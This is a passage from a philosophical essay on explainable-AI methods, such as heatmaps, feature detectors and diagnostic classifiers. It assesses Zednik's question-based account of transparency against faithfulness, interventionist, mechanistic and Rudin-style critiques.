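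| Diagnostic classifier, how | An answer even for distributed representations, if researchers can specify the candidate programs | Which information is available at which stage. Whether the network uses it needs a separate test. |
| Diagnostic classifier, intervening | No clear way to change the system's behaviour | Researchers have used classifiers to edit activations and change outputs in predicted ways. |

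Zednik's last verdict has held up worst. He saw a clear difference between feature detectors, which researchers can switch on and off, and diagnostic classifiers, which seemed useful only for reading activations. But *Under the Hood* had used a classifier to correct a language model's grammar in 2018, a year before his preprint, and the Othello experiments later changed single tiles of a board in the same way. A classifier gives a direction or gradient in activation space, which is enough for a researcher to edit the activations.

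His verdict on how-questions needs a smaller correction. An answer to a how-question must also cover the transitions between intermediate states, and a snow detector is only one such state. To explain how a network recognises ski resorts, one would have to say what the snow unit receives from earlier layers and how later layers combine its output with that of the units for mountains and trees. The classifiers for the arithmetic network came closer to a full answer because they followed a value through a sequence of symbols, but they did not show how the network computes each new value from the last.

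### Answers of the right kind that are false

A heatmap can give the kind of answer a person needs and still be unfaithful. Zednik's definition of transparency implies a requirement of faithfulness, though he does not list it separately. Under that definition, a system becomes transparent to a person who gains knowledge of the relevant elements, and a person cannot know something that is false.

He does not always hold the methods to this standard. His main example of a successful answer to a why-question is a set of heatmaps that layer-wise relevance propagation produced for handwritten digits. The highlighted pixels in one of them resemble a 2, and he concludes that the output is "2" because the image depicts a 2. The resemblance is weak evidence. If the digit is white on black and black pixels have the value 0, the basic rule of relevance propagation gives every black pixel a score of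 0. Only the strokes of the digit can then be highlighted, even in a network with random weights. To support the conclusion, one could erase the bottom stroke of the 2 and check whether the output changes to "7".

People can also misunderstand a true answer. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which is the information a system provides, from an interpretation, which is the understanding a person gains from it. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave 455 people a 16-question survey about heatmaps for an image classifier. The maps came from relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and LIME, in three colour schemes. On average, participants were 73% confident and 51.4% accurate. They recognised 69.6% of the positive cases and 33.2% of the negative ones. These two figures average exactly 51.4%, which suggests that the two kinds of case were equally common and that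 guessing would have scored about 50%.

The study is evidence against assuming that seeing a heatmap gives a person an answer, especially since participants were highly confident even though their accuracy was close to chance. However, it compared colour schemes, used a simplified task and included people with visual impairments, who did about as well as the others, so it does not show that a trained engineer would do as badly.

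### Hardware, or a position in the network

Zednik gives several reasons for asking which physical components carry out a computation. Some self-driving cars may process images on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, and an engineer could replace the part that carries a faulty detector. After a fatal crash, investigators may have to recover data from a machine that no longer runs. People whose records are "in the cloud" may want to know which country the computers are in, because laws differ between countries.

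None of the three methods answers these questions for a network on ordinary hardware, where no circuit is reserved for a particular unit. An engineer cannot learn which component to replace by ablating the snow unit. Zednik's claim that feature detectors sometimes answer where-questions therefore applies only when components are dedicated to particular units.

He and colleagues use "where" more loosely. Their implementational questions concern the role of individual layers, units and attention heads (the separate attention operations within one layer of a transformer). In this sense, the methods routinely answer where-questions. Diagnostic classifiers do so too, although Zednik thought they could show only that a representation exists somewhere in the system. Researchers now fit a separate classifier for each layer and each position in a text, and one of the experiments on arithmetic located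 two quantities at particular tokens. These classifiers show where information can be decoded, which may differ from where the network uses it.

### Whether units belong to the algorithm

The looser use of "where" also moves studies of units to a different level. Zednik puts the search for feature detectors at the algorithmic level, with an occasional contribution to the implementational one. In their review, He et al. argue that much interpretability research has concentrated on implementational questions and only begun on algorithmic ones. They classify measuring what a unit responds to and manipulating that unit as implementational methods, and decoding information from many units as an algorithmic one. They therefore place feature detectors and diagnostic classifiers on different levels, whereas Zednik treats them as two ways to answer the same question.

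Replacing h2 in the small network with two identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of −2 instead of −4, helps separate claims about the algorithm from claims about location. The network still counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count when both are, so the algorithm is the same, but two units now do what h2 did alone. The statement "something cancels the count at (1,1)" remains true because it is about the algorithm, but "h2 does it" no longer holds because it is about location. A typical finding about a feature detector, such as "unit 7 detects snow", combines both kinds of claim.

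*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels, and that not everyone accepts Marr's scheme. Newell (1982) and Anderson (1990) each proposed dividing the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the cognitive architecture that runs it. That division fits artificial networks well. The layers and units would be the architecture, which runs the algorithm and itself runs on chips. The where-question would then split into two, one about units and one about hardware, and most of the disagreement between Zednik and the 2024 review would disappear.

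The choice of level also affects whether two explanations conflict. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines networks that add numbers which wrap round, like the hours on a clock. Earlier analyses disagreed about how these networks work, and the paper attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that did not distinguish levels of abstraction. It describes a solution shared by circuits that differ in detail, and assigns this solution to Marr's computational level, although its title calls the solution an algorithm. Marr's levels are much more useful when researchers state which claims should still hold after a change of units, as the two copies of h2 illustrate, than when the levels serve only as labels.

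### Features that nobody recognises

Zednik doubts that any of the three methods will explain much if explanations have to mention features people recognise, because machine learning is valuable partly for finding subtle regularities that people miss. He points out that cognitive scientists have become more willing to describe the brain with mathematical models whose variables don't represent anything familiar, and asks whether researchers in explainable AI might do the same.

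Some of the questions can be answered well without saying what a network's values represent. The table of inputs and outputs for the small network answers the what-question without mentioning lamps. The arithmetic network's internal values changed more smoothly than a running total should. For how-questions, an equation for how its 15 activations change with each symbol might therefore predict its errors better than describing them as a running total would. Engineers could use such an equation even if no step in it had a name.

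Why-questions are harder to answer in this way. Suppose the loan program sorts applicants by a complicated combination of age, income and address that predicts repayment but corresponds to no concept anyone has. A statistician could confirm the match between f and f′, but the rejected applicant would still have no answer they could understand or dispute. Zednik accepts that laypeople need to know why a bank rejected them, and suggests that society could rely on expert witnesses in such cases, as courts do for other technical matters.

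An expert could well protect the applicant's rights, but the system would still not be transparent to the applicant, who would be relying on the expert's knowledge of the relevant elements without having it. Explanation therefore does not require recognisable features in general, though explaining a system to someone without technical training often does.

### Prediction and intervention

Other philosophers start from what an explanation should enable people to do. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward defended an interventionist account, on which an explanation has to show how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. On this account, A affects B only if some possible change to A would change B, solely through A. By this test, h3 in the small network explains nothing about the output, however well it tracks x1, because no change to h3 changes y. The copyright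 tag passes the test because adding or removing it changed the classifier's answer.

Woodward's account supplies a test, which Zednik's scheme lacks, for whether an answer about causes is true. The test applies to inputs, units and whole groups of activations, so it works for three of the four questions. It fits why-questions less well. The match between the staircase lamp and the network is not causal, because rewiring the lamp does not affect the network and retraining the network does not affect the lamp. But researchers can change the training data and train again to test whether the regularity in the data produced the behaviour, as some did by planting artificial cues in training images.

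In 2024 Zednik himself moved closer to an interventionist standard. In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) call existing methods "explanatorily deficient". Top-down methods, such as LIME, describe and predict behaviour but do not identify anything inside the system to change. A map that marks a cat's pointy ears may seem a plausible explanation, but the system may not represent ears at all. Bottom-up methods, such as feature visualisation, identify internal parts but reveal little about the system's overall behaviour. In their view, trust requires both kinds of knowledge. A bank has to predict that its program will treat women and men equally, and a carmaker has to know what to change if a vision system overlooks cyclists.

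This standard is stricter than the 2019 one, which required a method only to answer one person's question. The two are compatible if they apply to different tasks. A teller looking for a typing error does not need a way to edit the program's internal states, but a company that vouches for the program might. The criticism of feature visualisation also does not apply to Zednik's earlier definition of a feature detector, which already required the unit to affect the output.

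As a remedy, Budding and Zednik recommend cognitive models, which describe a process in a way that reproduces behaviour and shows where researchers can intervene. They see promising examples in causal abstraction and in mechanistic interpretability, which divides a network's task into smaller functions and looks for the structures that perform them. But these two requirements are too weak without a limit on how complicated the alignment map between the algorithm and the network can be. Sutter and colleagues showed that, with a complicated enough map, an algorithm can meet both requirements even for a network with random weights.

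### Whole mechanisms and simpler models

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object to matching single methods to particular people and situations, an approach they call divide and conquer. They count Zednik's paper as part of the literature that takes this approach. They accept that no single method suits everybody and that a single method can be enough to explain a single output. But they think safety requires knowing how a trained system works as a whole, because nobody can test it on every input it might receive. They want researchers to work as biologists do, by breaking the system down into functional parts, manipulating each part to find out what it does, and showing how the parts work together to produce the behaviour. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) also makes a philosophical case for explanations of this type.

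Kästner and Crook's best example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. They say that ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. A heatmap might well mark the label, but it would not explain why the model relied on the word instead of the fruit. Researchers then found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict in other cases.

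The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kästner and Crook draw. The discovery that explained the error was about a type of unit, so it came from a search for feature detectors and didn't require a description of the whole of CLIP. The researchers explained the error by connecting this finding with a pattern in CLIP's behaviour. Kästner and Crook have good reason to demand such connections. They cite Freiesleben, who concluded in 2024 that neither feature visualisation nor Network Dissection is enough to establish what a part of a network does. They also concede that their approach takes much more time and labour. It still has the problem that several mechanisms may fit the same evidence, as they did even in networks trained on XOR.

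Cynthia Rudin draws the opposite lesson from the shortcomings of single methods. In a 2019 paper that Kästner and Crook quote, she wrote that these methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing". For high-stakes decisions, she recommends using models that people can understand from the start. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because one that matched the original model in every respect would be that model, and the original would be unnecessary.

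This argument works against explanations that stand in for a whole network, such as a small decision tree that imitates it. It works less well against answers to narrower questions. The gradient at one input exactly describes the effect of tiny changes to that input, and an ablation shows exactly what the network does without a given unit, although neither reproduces the network. The practical recommendation is more convincing in the loan example. Rudin maintains that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, and income and age are such variables. If a bank can use a short list of points for each factor with no loss of accuracy, the applicant, the teller and the regulator can all find the answers to their questions in the list. The case is weaker for photographs because individual pixels have no such meaning.

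### Heatmaps and classifiers as tools of exploration

All these standards assume that the methods are meant to deliver finished explanations. In *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Zednik and Boelsen (2020) describe how scientists can also use the methods to find out what a model is a model of, to look for causes in complicated systems, and to generate hypotheses about the algorithms that minds and brains use. The journal version, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes examples from medical science, where the methods can help researchers define more precisely which phenomenon they want to study.

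The standard for exploration is lower, because a hypothesis can be worth testing before anyone knows whether it is true. By this standard, the heatmap of the horse picture succeeded as soon as it led somebody to look at the copyright tag. Zednik and Boelsen's second use needs the most caution. A network trained to predict a disease may rely on a feature that merely accompanies the disease, as the network in the tank story relied on the weather. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would then show only what the network uses, and medical researchers would need a separate study to learn whether that feature is related to the cause of the disease.

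*Put it to the Test* links exploration back to explanation by arguing that the results of these methods can contribute to genuine scientific understanding if they are testable and part of a wider research process. Many of the results in the table above can be tested. A researcher who sees relevance on a copyright tag can predict what will happen when the tag is moved to another picture, and one who decodes a running total can predict what editing it will do. A Guided Backpropagation map is a poor starting point even for exploration, because it highlights much the same edges in the picture whatever the network has learned.
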